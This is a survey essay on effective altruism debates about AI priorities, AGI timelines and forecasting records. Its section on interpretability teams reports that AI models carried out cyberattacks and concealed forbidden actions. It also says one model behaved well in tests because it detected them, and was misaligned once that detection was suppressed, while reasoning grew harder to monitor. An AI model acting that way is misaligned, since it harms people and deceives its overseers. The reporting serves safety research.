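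A third reader suggested a milder claim, that AI removes 50 to 90% of the value of other causes. The reply was that no single percentage fits every cause, because AI can also make a project more valuable. For example, restricting the ingredients for biological weapons does only moderate good while most would-be attackers don't know how to use them. If AI supplies that knowledge, the restrictions matter much more. The reader doubted that many such cases existed and wanted strong arguments for each. Someone else worried that people would ask whether their current work was useless, when they should ask whether they could do more good elsewhere.

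People working on any cause can also plan for AI without leaving their field. Rising Academies, a network of schools, tested an AI mathematics tutor on WhatsApp with 637 pupils in Ghana. After eight months, pupils who used the tutor had gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.12 for the others. However, a quarter of the pupils had dropped out of the trial. An education charity that ignores such tools may be making a mistake, even if none of its staff should move into AI safety.

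### MacAskill's third way

By autumn 2025 some people saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that had found the right problem and could now fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) proposed a third way, in which helping society through the arrival of AGI would become a central mission of the movement.

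He meant much more than preventing AI from escaping control. His list included stopping small groups from using AI to seize power, deciding what character AI systems should have and whether they deserve rights, protecting people from machine persuasion, and governing outer space. He suggested rough shares for the movement's effort:

| | Suggested share |
|---|---|
| Teaching | 30% or more on causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health |
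| Online debate | About 50% on the transition to a post-AGI society |
| People | About 15% working mainly outside the classic causes, rising to 30% or more, with at least half of members considering a later move |

The plan treats AI safety as a classic cause, so it would draw people away from AI safety as well as global health. MacAskill thought the newer fields needed people more. Some technical safety researchers could start on about $1 million a year, including equity, while public campaigners earned far less and received more abuse. The newer fields also suited students better, because a typical 20-year-old would need three years of preparation before contributing to AI safety. That might be too late if AGI came soon, but questions about power and rights would remain after it arrived. He conceded that the new fields had few organisations to join, so most people should prepare for them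 while doing something else. He also saw a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass people within ten years, and planned to reconsider his own focus after five years.

In the comments, Ord defended the plan even for people who think an AI takeover is very likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a takeover and, if people avoid it, a 90% chance that they waste most of the future's potential anyway. The chance of a future close to the best possible is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Removing either danger completely raises it to 10%, but halving both raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. MacAskill gave a case less favourable to the plan, in which people who avoid a takeover would lose only half the future's value. Ending the takeover risk would then secure 50% of the possible value, and halving both problems would secure 41%, but he thought halving both was probably easier.

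The calculation assumes that people can still influence the second danger. RobertM, another commenter, expected superintelligence to end human control over the future, whether the result was good or bad. In that case, preserving democracy now matters mainly if it makes a friendly superintelligence more likely. Wei Dai thought some of the newer problems would take decades to solve, and feared that a movement built around them would have an incentive to believe it had the answers, making a long pause in AI development harder to secure. MacAskill favoured slowing down, but expected a delay of a few months to bring more benefit per month than a delay of decades.

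Nick Laing, who had criticised the 80,000 Hours announcement, objected to judging a movement by its new ideas. He pointed out that GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, its highest total yet. MacAskill agreed that this was a success, but said effective altruists were supposed to ask whether they were doing the most good, not just a lot of it.

### Building the movement for AI's sake

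Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, gave a different reason for keeping the movement going. Nobody has a reliable method for making AGI go well that could be scaled up with more staff and money, so the field needs people who can reconsider their plans as they learn. It also needs people who reason openly about right and wrong, because common-sense morality gives little guidance on whether an AI system should have rights, and the industry's money and power encourage other motives. Koehler thought effective altruism encouraged both habits better than the professional AI safety field did, and that a new movement would take too long to build.

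The evidence is mostly insiders' experience. One commenter, who admitted to knowing many effective altruists, listed a dozen or so prominent people in AI safety who held values similar to the movement's or had taken part in its discussions. The commenter titotal replied that AI companies had more influence over the technology, and that safety researchers' values mattered little if the researchers had no say at those companies.

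Holly Elmore, who had organised protests against Meta, wrote that the movement's AI safety work had become "a talent program for Anthropic". She thought growth would send more young people to AI companies without teaching them to think flexibly. Ben West answered that effective altruists were still the ones doing the unglamorous work. He guessed that they made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on.

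Koehler's argument gives people who care about AI a reason to value the movement. It gives less reason to a malaria researcher, who may not want to belong to a community that others maintain mainly for AI's sake. Koehler added in a note that it was worth having people who could move away from AI if something more pressing came up.

### Principles first

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and main forum, rejects the idea that effective altruism should commit itself to one cause. *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, by its chief executive, Robinson (2024), names four principles that members share: helping more individuals is better than helping fewer, people should look for the truth instead of defending their own ideas, help should go where the need is greatest, and limited time and money force people to choose. Robinson thinks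 a community built on these principles can change direction when the facts change, and he gives his own history as an example. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety, but he took it seriously only after joining Open Philanthropy to work on other problems and spending many hours with people who shared his values but ranked causes differently.

In practice the centre still leans towards AI and other existential risks. At its main conferences in 2023, a third of the content on the three main stages covered no particular cause. Of the rest, 64% concerned existential risk, 21% global health and 15% animal welfare. Robinson acknowledged that most of the centre's money came from an Open Philanthropy team focused on catastrophic risks, which limited what the centre could do for other causes. He also worried that deferring to leaders who already favoured existential risk could create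 an echo chamber. MacAskill, by contrast, worried that "principles-first" might become an excuse for keeping the same old causes.

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum*, the number of people taking part in its programmes grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, after declining in the previous two years. Its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. These figures count against the idea that the movement is dying, but the growth in participants does not show how many care about causes other than AI.

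hbesceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, supported the principles but thought the centre was too concerned with growth. On this view, the centre should ask whether members actually live by the principles, and there were serious reasons to think they had become more ideological and less interested in the truth.

### What the members disagree about

Part of the disagreement is factual, including when AGI will arrive, whether it would end factory farming, and whether a grant to an AI project achieves anything. Yarrow Bouchard, who had felt at home in the movement around 2015, when global poverty came first and AGI was a marginal interest, wrote that AGI had since taken over. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, arguing that language models mostly memorise and cannot handle truly new problems. A commenter pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a test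 of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, where the best score had risen from under 10% to 29% within months. Scores have kept rising since then, which is strong evidence against dismissing AGI so confidently, though a puzzle test can't show when AI will run a hospital.

Better forecasts would not settle every disagreement about which causes to support. A donor who wants to be confident of having helped somebody can prefer bednets to a gamble with a higher expected value. Another commenter on MacAskill's proposal objected that members who give to AI safety must trust their leaders' brilliance and cannot judge the results, while anyone can see that a poor person is suffering and needs help. People also disagree about how much animals or possible future people count. MacAskill thinks the disagreement about future people matters less than it used to, because such rapid change would affect people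 so soon that ordinary concern for the next generations is reason enough to care about it.

People who agree on all of this can still want different things from a community. In August 2025, *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, by Matt Reardon (writing as Mjreard), described a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now said only that they worked on AI safety. The following March Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, promised in the title of another post that effective altruism would be great again. He thought that after the collapse of FTX, a prominent effective altruist donor's cryptocurrency exchange, the movement had lost confidence, retreated into professional AI jobs, and stopped teaching people how it had reached its conclusions. He wanted local groups where newcomers would work through the whole argument and tell older members where they were wrong.

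One commenter doubted that a movement could stay stable if its members valued the tools of reasoning above any conclusion but also treated AI safety as settled. Another saw a practical difficulty because half the potential audience thought AI was the biggest thing happening and half thought it was overhyped. Reardon replied that this disagreement was not an obstacle, because people should come to effective altruism to form their views.

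The member outside AI who had found the conferences less useful asked Reardon what kind of community he had in mind: a professional network, something like a church, a group of friends with a common interest, or a club for a shared activity. She thought a professional network made less and less sense for a movement with many causes. A church or a group of friends seemed more promising to her, and Reardon agreed. He did not mind specialists going elsewhere for professional help, because he thought the movement was for choosing a cause and staying motivated.

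That answer puts Reardon at odds with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he thinks counts a programme as a success when participants take certain kinds of jobs. He said he was "maximizing EA ideas" rather than impact, although he would consider the project a failure if very few people went on to do ambitious, useful work. He would judge it by whether the people he met gave him good arguments against his own opinions.

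## 2022 to 2026: how urgency changes research priorities

Effective altruists who have already chosen to focus on AI still disagree about which projects to pursue. Someone who expects AGI within three years will favour work that pays off quickly and applies to current models. Theoretical research that needs ten years, a doctorate or a new institute will look too slow. The field may reach 2040 with outdated tools and too few trained people if researchers act on this forecast and AGI takes longer. But if they ignore the forecast and it is right, their best ideas may be half finished when someone needs them.

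### When work does the most good

In July 2014, when most of the danger from AI seemed decades away, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* whether an hour of work does more good early or late. His reason for waiting was "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant threats poorly. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was greater, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

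Other kinds of work gain from an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course sooner. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than at the end, and an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of other people's work. Some research also has to be done in stages, each building on the last, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He thought early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. He therefore advised the movement to recruit and set its course first, then build up flexible resources such as money and influence, and leave most specialist research until later. He made an exception for early research that would test whether a risk was credible or persuade academics to work on it.

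This advice assumed plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. If only three years remain, the same reasoning favours the opposite order. Nearsightedness is less of a problem because researchers can study systems much like the dangerous ones, and growth has little time to compound. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years but only 1.7 times as large in three. People who expect short timelines therefore have reason to start with the specialist research that Ord put last, and to cut the recruiting and training that he put first.

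### An emergency without a map

By 2022 some people were putting parts of their lives on hold because they considered AI an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon proposed two tests for such sacrifices. The first is how long the emergency will last. Someone with five hours to fix a problem may do well to skip sleep, but someone with a year will get more done after a normal night's sleep.

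The second test is whether people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose the house without the next mortgage payment knows exactly what they need, so a mind-numbing second job may be worth taking. Salamon thought nobody knew so precisely what to do about AI risk. Without that knowledge, a person's general abilities are more likely to help than whatever they could gain by sacrificing them. Among these she counted wide reading, scientific knowledge, engineering skill, friendships and practice at finishing projects. She would not have been surprised if the greatest danger came within a couple of years or after more than thirty, but her conclusion depended more on the lack of knowledge than on the date. She suspected that even over five years, many people who were burning themselves out would have contributed at least as much by building general abilities.

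Under her second test, short timelines do not automatically justify dropping foundational research, because that research is one way a field comes to understand its problems. She supported alignment experiments whose value was obvious. As an example of a bad trade, she described effective altruists exhausting themselves in more or less random machine-learning internships.

A commenter thought the post was one-sided, arguing that many people need to hear that they could attempt more, and that preventing a catastrophe is also a way to protect one's plans for a family. Salamon replied partly from experience. Around 2016 she had wanted a child but decided to wait because she thought timelines were short and she could contribute to AI safety. After a while, she wrote, she found it difficult to care about anything. Her experience illustrates a harm that people planning for the next three years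 are likely to overlook, though one case can't show how common it is.

### How much depends on the date?

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, doubted that better forecasts would change much. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), he accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away. But within a more reasonable range of timelines, he thought most of the necessary work was the same: better assessment of the risks of AI systems, cooperation between developers, serious regulation, basic safety research, and competent people in companies and governments. He also thought the main use of surveys and forecasts was to show that AGI this century was a serious possibility, which they had already done.

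He had seen that a correct forecast could be of little help. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022. When it did, they still had to examine each system, coordinate with other organisations and alert people who had ignored the earlier predictions. He thought some of the risks had been impossible to anticipate.

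Brundage's argument works best for work that hardly anyone is doing. If no company assesses its models properly, somebody should start, whether AGI is five years away or twenty. The argument works less well for choices between options that take different amounts of time, such as whether to fund a doctorate or a six-month fellowship. In 2025 a critic of a similar argument listed other choices that depend on when AGI arrives, including which American administration to prepare for and how much effort to put into models like today's. Brundage had said that realistic examples of timelines changing policy would make him reconsider.

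### Three dates for automated AI research

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to work out which choices depend on when that transition happens. Its rough note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

If automation comes in 2027, one of the leading American companies very likely achieves it first, and AI then improves very quickly, mostly through better software. Governments have barely adopted AI and have no binding treaties about it. The AI safety community is fairly rich because its members own shares in AI companies, but it cannot spend most of the money in time. If automation comes in 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, today's front-runners may have fallen behind, and society has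 had a decade to get used to AI. If it comes in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had almost twenty more years to learn and save, but may find few good uses for its money. Progress after automation is probably slower in the later scenarios, so people may have time to assign large numbers of human-level AI workers to safety problems.

Which projects look best depends on when advanced AI arrives. Detailed plans that use only existing techniques are most valuable if it arrives in 2027. Giving talks to school and college students, or backing a candidate for state office who may later reach a more powerful one, does far more good if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. Building a safety field in China is also more valuable on the later dates because it would take a long time, and it matters more if China might lead in AI. Researchers can't postpone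 all of this work until they learn the date, because some of it has to start early.

### What makes a contribution count

Leverage is the difference that a given amount of work or money makes if AGI arrives at a particular time. For work against an AI takeover, Forethought splits it in two:

leverage = reduction in the chance of a takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

The usual argument for concentrating on short timelines is that a takeover is more likely if AI arrives soon, and that fewer people would be working to prevent it. This leaves out the time the field would have to grow if AI arrived later. If the movement's resources grow by 10 to 25% a year, they will be two to six times as large after eight more years. In its EA Forum footnotes, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* bases that range partly on Benjamin Todd's estimate that the number of effective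 altruists grew by 10 to 20% a year from 2015 to 2020.

The second part matters because people could prevent a takeover and still waste the future. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of avoiding four other kinds of failure. Each estimate assumes that there is no takeover and that the conditions higher in the table hold. Taylor's figures come first.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
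| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power lies with people whose values are good enough | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They neither lock in mistakes nor fail to strike deals with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
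| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both think the future is worth most if the date is 2035. An early date makes it easier for a few people to seize power while AI is improving fast. Taylor put the risk of an American coup at 22% in the 2027 world and 7% in the 2045 world, assuming the United States had become dominant. A late date gives authoritarian governments more influence. Her estimate of the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over everyone else rises from 10% to 50%.

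Taylor is far more optimistic than MacAskill about people's values, but this makes little difference to the comparison, which depends on the ratio between dates. By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027, and by MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. The 2045 column is less reliable, because Taylor's four estimates for that date multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 printed in the note. Correcting this narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but does not change their order.

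The ranking of 2035 over 2027 is fragile for a different reason. Taylor called several of her figures "illegible guesses", and both authors said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They considered the method more important than the numbers.

Suppose the two dates are equally likely, and someone could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world. On these figures, they should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately may be able to do this. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry.

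Planning for later dates makes most sense for work that aims to improve the future if AI does not take over, such as preventing coups. That work is wasted if AI does take over, and according to the paper, a takeover is less likely when society has had longer to prepare. The paper tentatively suggests that people in these fields plan for around 2045. It leaves open whether they could achieve more by then, because governments or Chinese companies may be in charge of the leading projects and safety researchers would have less influence over them. The recommendation covers several of the newer fields that MacAskill had urged on the movement in 2025, including protection against AI-assisted seizures of power.

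### Probability times leverage

The choice also depends on how likely each date is. The rule is to multiply each scenario's probability by the leverage within it and compare the results. The next table uses rounded versions of Taylor's values, with the 2027 future set to 1. The probabilities and the amounts of risk each person can remove are invented.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 40% | 30% |
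| Value of a future without takeover | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Risk the researcher can remove | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Researcher's result | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Risk the donor can remove | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Donor's result | 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

The experienced researcher should aim at 2027, though the margin is small, and the donor should aim at 2035. They share the same forecast but reach different answers because the researcher can start work immediately, while the donor needs time to spend money well. If the chance of the 2027 scenario falls to 20% and that of the 2035 scenario rises to 50%, the researcher's results become 0.60 for 2027 and 0.98 for 2035, so both should aim at 2035.

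The first column also changes as the deadline approaches. In January 2026 a researcher had almost two years to affect the 2027 world, but by December only about thirteen months remained, too few for an eighteen-month project.

Delaney similarly concludes in *What timelines to act on* that people at leading AI developers or in key government posts should concentrate more on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. Ord returned to the question in 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, which argued that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date and that the movement should therefore treat its work as a portfolio. If different people prepare for different dates, each person does not have to hedge across all of them.

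### The case for betting on an early date

The strongest reason to concentrate on short timelines is that hardly anyone would be ready if AGI arrived soon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that if AGI is slow to arrive, many more people will probably turn to the problem, including world leaders. By the test that 80,000 Hours uses to rank problems, one extra person enlarges a field of 1,000 by 0.1%, but a field of 20,000 by 0.005%. If equal percentage increases did equal good, that person would achieve twenty times as much by joining the smaller field.

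Forethought accepts much of this. It expects governments and other donors to take on more of the work if they have longer to notice the danger, and it expects the total risk to be lower, which leaves less to reduce. It also points out that many safety researchers currently work at or with the leading AI companies, which makes developers more likely to adopt a new method or take an unusual concern seriously, though that influence may not last until 2045.

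Wrongly expecting AGI early may also do less harm than wrongly expecting it late. A commenter on Ord's 2026 essay expected most work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI came late, but thought work aimed at long timelines tended to be less useful if AGI came early. For example, a team that builds a monitoring tool for next year's models will still have its staff and experience in 2035, while an unfinished ten-year theory may be useless in 2028.

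But the figure of twenty holds only if another researcher can still achieve something in the time available. Nobody can train a new specialist in a year, and a company in a race may not adopt a safety method that delays its next model. A field may be empty because people have neglected it or because there is nothing useful to do yet. The transfer argument also works better for people than for whole fields. One experienced researcher can move from monitors to theory when the forecast changes, but if nobody has taught the theory for ten years, there may be no one left who can teach it.

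### An interpretability team changes course

One recent example comes from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team had mainly been working towards a full understanding of these networks, by breaking them down into parts and describing how the parts produce behaviour. Over the past year, it had moved towards work that was likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

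One reason Lindsey gave was that the team increasingly needed its methods to catch and explain misbehaviour in current models. Claude and other AI models had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another was that reading a model's written reasoning was becoming a less reliable check. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

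The team's old goal, a complete account of the network, had also proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already bases monitors for deployed models on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team stopped treating the complete account as its main aim but continued some basic research on how models think and how their training carries over to new situations.

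These reasons concern systems that people already use, so they would matter even if AGI were fifteen years away. They also do fairly well on Salamon's second test. In 2022 she thought that people had no accurate map of what to do about AI risk, but a team investigating a particular cyberattack knows what it has to explain and can check whether a monitor would have caught it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a change from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that researchers must solve for AGI to go well, with progress measured on concrete test tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had shown no misalignment in existing tests, apparently because it could detect that it was being tested. Researchers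 suppressed the internal signal for being tested, using a simple technique that worked better than more complex ones, and misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%.

DeepMind's team was also disappointed with its earlier work. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, secondary networks trained to separate a model's internal activity into understandable features. The team later thought it had measured progress badly and had learned little in the first six months about whether the method could do what the team hoped.

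Doubts about a method matter as much as timelines, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team can build monitors worth 10 units whenever AGI arrives, or pursue a full theory worth 40 if it gets ten years and nothing if it doesn't. If the team builds monitors and AGI takes longer than ten years, it gives up 30 units. If it pursues the theory and AGI comes sooner, it gives up 10. It should therefore choose monitors only if it is more than 75% sure that AGI will arrive within ten years.

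Suppose the theory has only an even chance of working, even if the team has ten years to develop it. Its expected value in the slow world falls to 20, and the team should choose monitors if it thinks AGI is more than 50% likely within ten years. If the theory has a one in four chance of working, its expected value there is 10, and monitors are at least as good whenever AGI arrives. A team could therefore abandon a long research programme without believing in short timelines.

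Some researchers think the chances of fully explaining how neural networks work have improved. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron and must be untangled before anyone can understand them. In InceptionV1, an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer had seemed easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100% of them were.

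Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses checked in one modern language model have a single main function. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and knowing what a neuron responds to is far from explaining why a model lied. But if the hypothesis is right, the two teams reduced their work on the full theory just as it was becoming more promising.

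### Has urgency distorted the field?

One critic of DeepMind's change complained that most AI safety researchers of the current generation were no longer trying to solve alignment and instead looked for easy measures that AI companies might accept. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that produced results within ten years. The critic thought effective altruism might be partly to blame, because it encourages people to justify each project by its expected impact. Another researcher replied that many people sincerely expect modest methods to reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress happens that way. A longtime sceptic of interpretability thought the field had invested far too much in it and should have expected the disappointing results.

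Researchers would need counts of who worked on what over several years to show that urgency had distorted the field. They would also need evidence that short timelines caused the changes and that the work people dropped would have done more good. The available evidence is thin. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting current models so that they behave better. This is weak evidence that urgency has focused the field on the present, because most of the industry pays for this work and companies want well-behaved products whatever they believe about AGI.

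The same review gives estimates of 100 to 200 staff for *Reverse engineering*, which covers attempts to explain networks in full, and 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. Some people appear under both headings, but on these figures the ambitious programme still had more people in 2025 than the practical one that DeepMind recommended. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, and one year's estimates cannot show whether the balance was changing. Delaney has suggested that somebody analyse how the safety community divides its effort between timelines.

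The other evidence consists of impressions. A reader of Forethought's note thought the community gave too little priority to medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social pressure. In 2025 the leader of an American campaign for a pause reported seeing people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which was usually worse. Several people who had asked the campaign for career advice assumed that a doctorate was out of the question. The leader thought they were wrong to count only the work they would do after graduating, because a doctoral student often has an income, flexible hours and a campus full of people to organise.

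## 2020 to 2026: how the forecasts fared and how near the danger looks now

Whether effective altruists should prepare for advanced AI in 2027 or in 2045 depends on forecasts of when it will arrive. By late 2026, they could compare six years of these forecasts with events. The best known came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who estimated in a 2020 draft report that transformative AI had an even chance of arriving by about 2050.

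### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra started by asking how much calculation nature needs to produce intelligence, which is why people call the report "biological anchors". She estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. A person has lived about 10^9 seconds by the age of 32, so growing up takes about

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

A machine that learned as efficiently as a child might need that much computation to train. Cotra thought this was probably too low and gave it little weight. Her highest anchor, about 10^41 operations, is all the computation that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She put most weight on estimates in between, for training a neural network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain.

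She then projected that the computation needed would fall as researchers found more efficient methods, and that the computation a developer could afford would grow as chips got cheaper and budgets rose. For each year she worked out the probability that somebody could afford the training, which passed 50% in about 2050.

Cotra badly underestimated how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed for a given result. She expected it to halve every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold. In August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra brought her median forecast forward to about 2040.

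### Did it mislead the funders?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked readers of the EA Forum to check an accusation he had been making in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the movement's Oxford wing had expected AGI in 30 years or more, had put the chance of ruin below 10%, and had let those beliefs decide who got money. His examples were Cotra's report and an essay by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, which multiplied six probabilities to reach a risk of about 5%. Yudkowsky thinks this method makes almost any disaster look unlikely. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the sort of worldview the two documents represented.

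He was unimpressed by the reminder that Open Philanthropy had always allowed a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared it to a man in an expensive suit telling the passengers of a sinking ship that it has a 10% chance of going down within the week. He wanted evidence that before ChatGPT someone with shorter timelines and a worse outlook had controlled substantial funds, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views rather than just letting dissenters speak.

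The replies were mostly about what people had believed. One respondent had run an exercise in 2017 with well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people's median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the list was 2034. Ord's median at the time was about 2032. Someone also had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

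These replies seriously weaken the claim about Oxford's dates. They don't settle the claim about money, because a researcher's private median forecast doesn't show which view determined the grants. Open Philanthropy became the field's main funder despite the long median, though that median may have affected which projects got money. MIRI got little, but the foundation's advisers had also thought poorly of its papers.

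Yudkowsky's timelines are hard to compare with Cotra's because he usually declined to give dates. When he attacked her report in 2021, he conceded that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. That has held up better than Cotra's 2050, but it is much vaguer. The forecasters disagreed more about what would happen once AGI arrived. Yudkowsky expected it to kill everyone by default, while Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's 5% implied that people would probably survive. Carlsmith had raised his figure to more than 10% by May 2022. Nothing that has happened since can show which of them was right.

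### Eighteen months of predictions

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18.

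| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
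| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers, median: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd had given the mathematics result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He blames two mistakes for most of his forecasts that were too slow. First, he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, because in early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Second, he treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

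The misses are less independent than they look in the table. Better models raise scores in mathematics and programming together, and sales follow, so someone who misjudged the general pace would get all of these wrong at once. Other forecasts did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose median respondent expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual best was 40.7%. The survey's one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none.

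One forecast, the detailed 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. It described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, later raised that estimate to about 75%. However, the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

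All this is a reason to distrust narrow forecasts in either direction. Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure of, and they could answer with a range as wide as 0 to 100. Their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that, on a typical question, at most half could be right whatever happened.

### From 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts several times a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless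 someone deliberately slowed it down, as they wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

Others expect a much longer wait. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published the views of a panel of experts and superforecasters, and on 27 November the researcher Ege Erdil gave his own in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
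| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Panel, experts | AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Panel, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |

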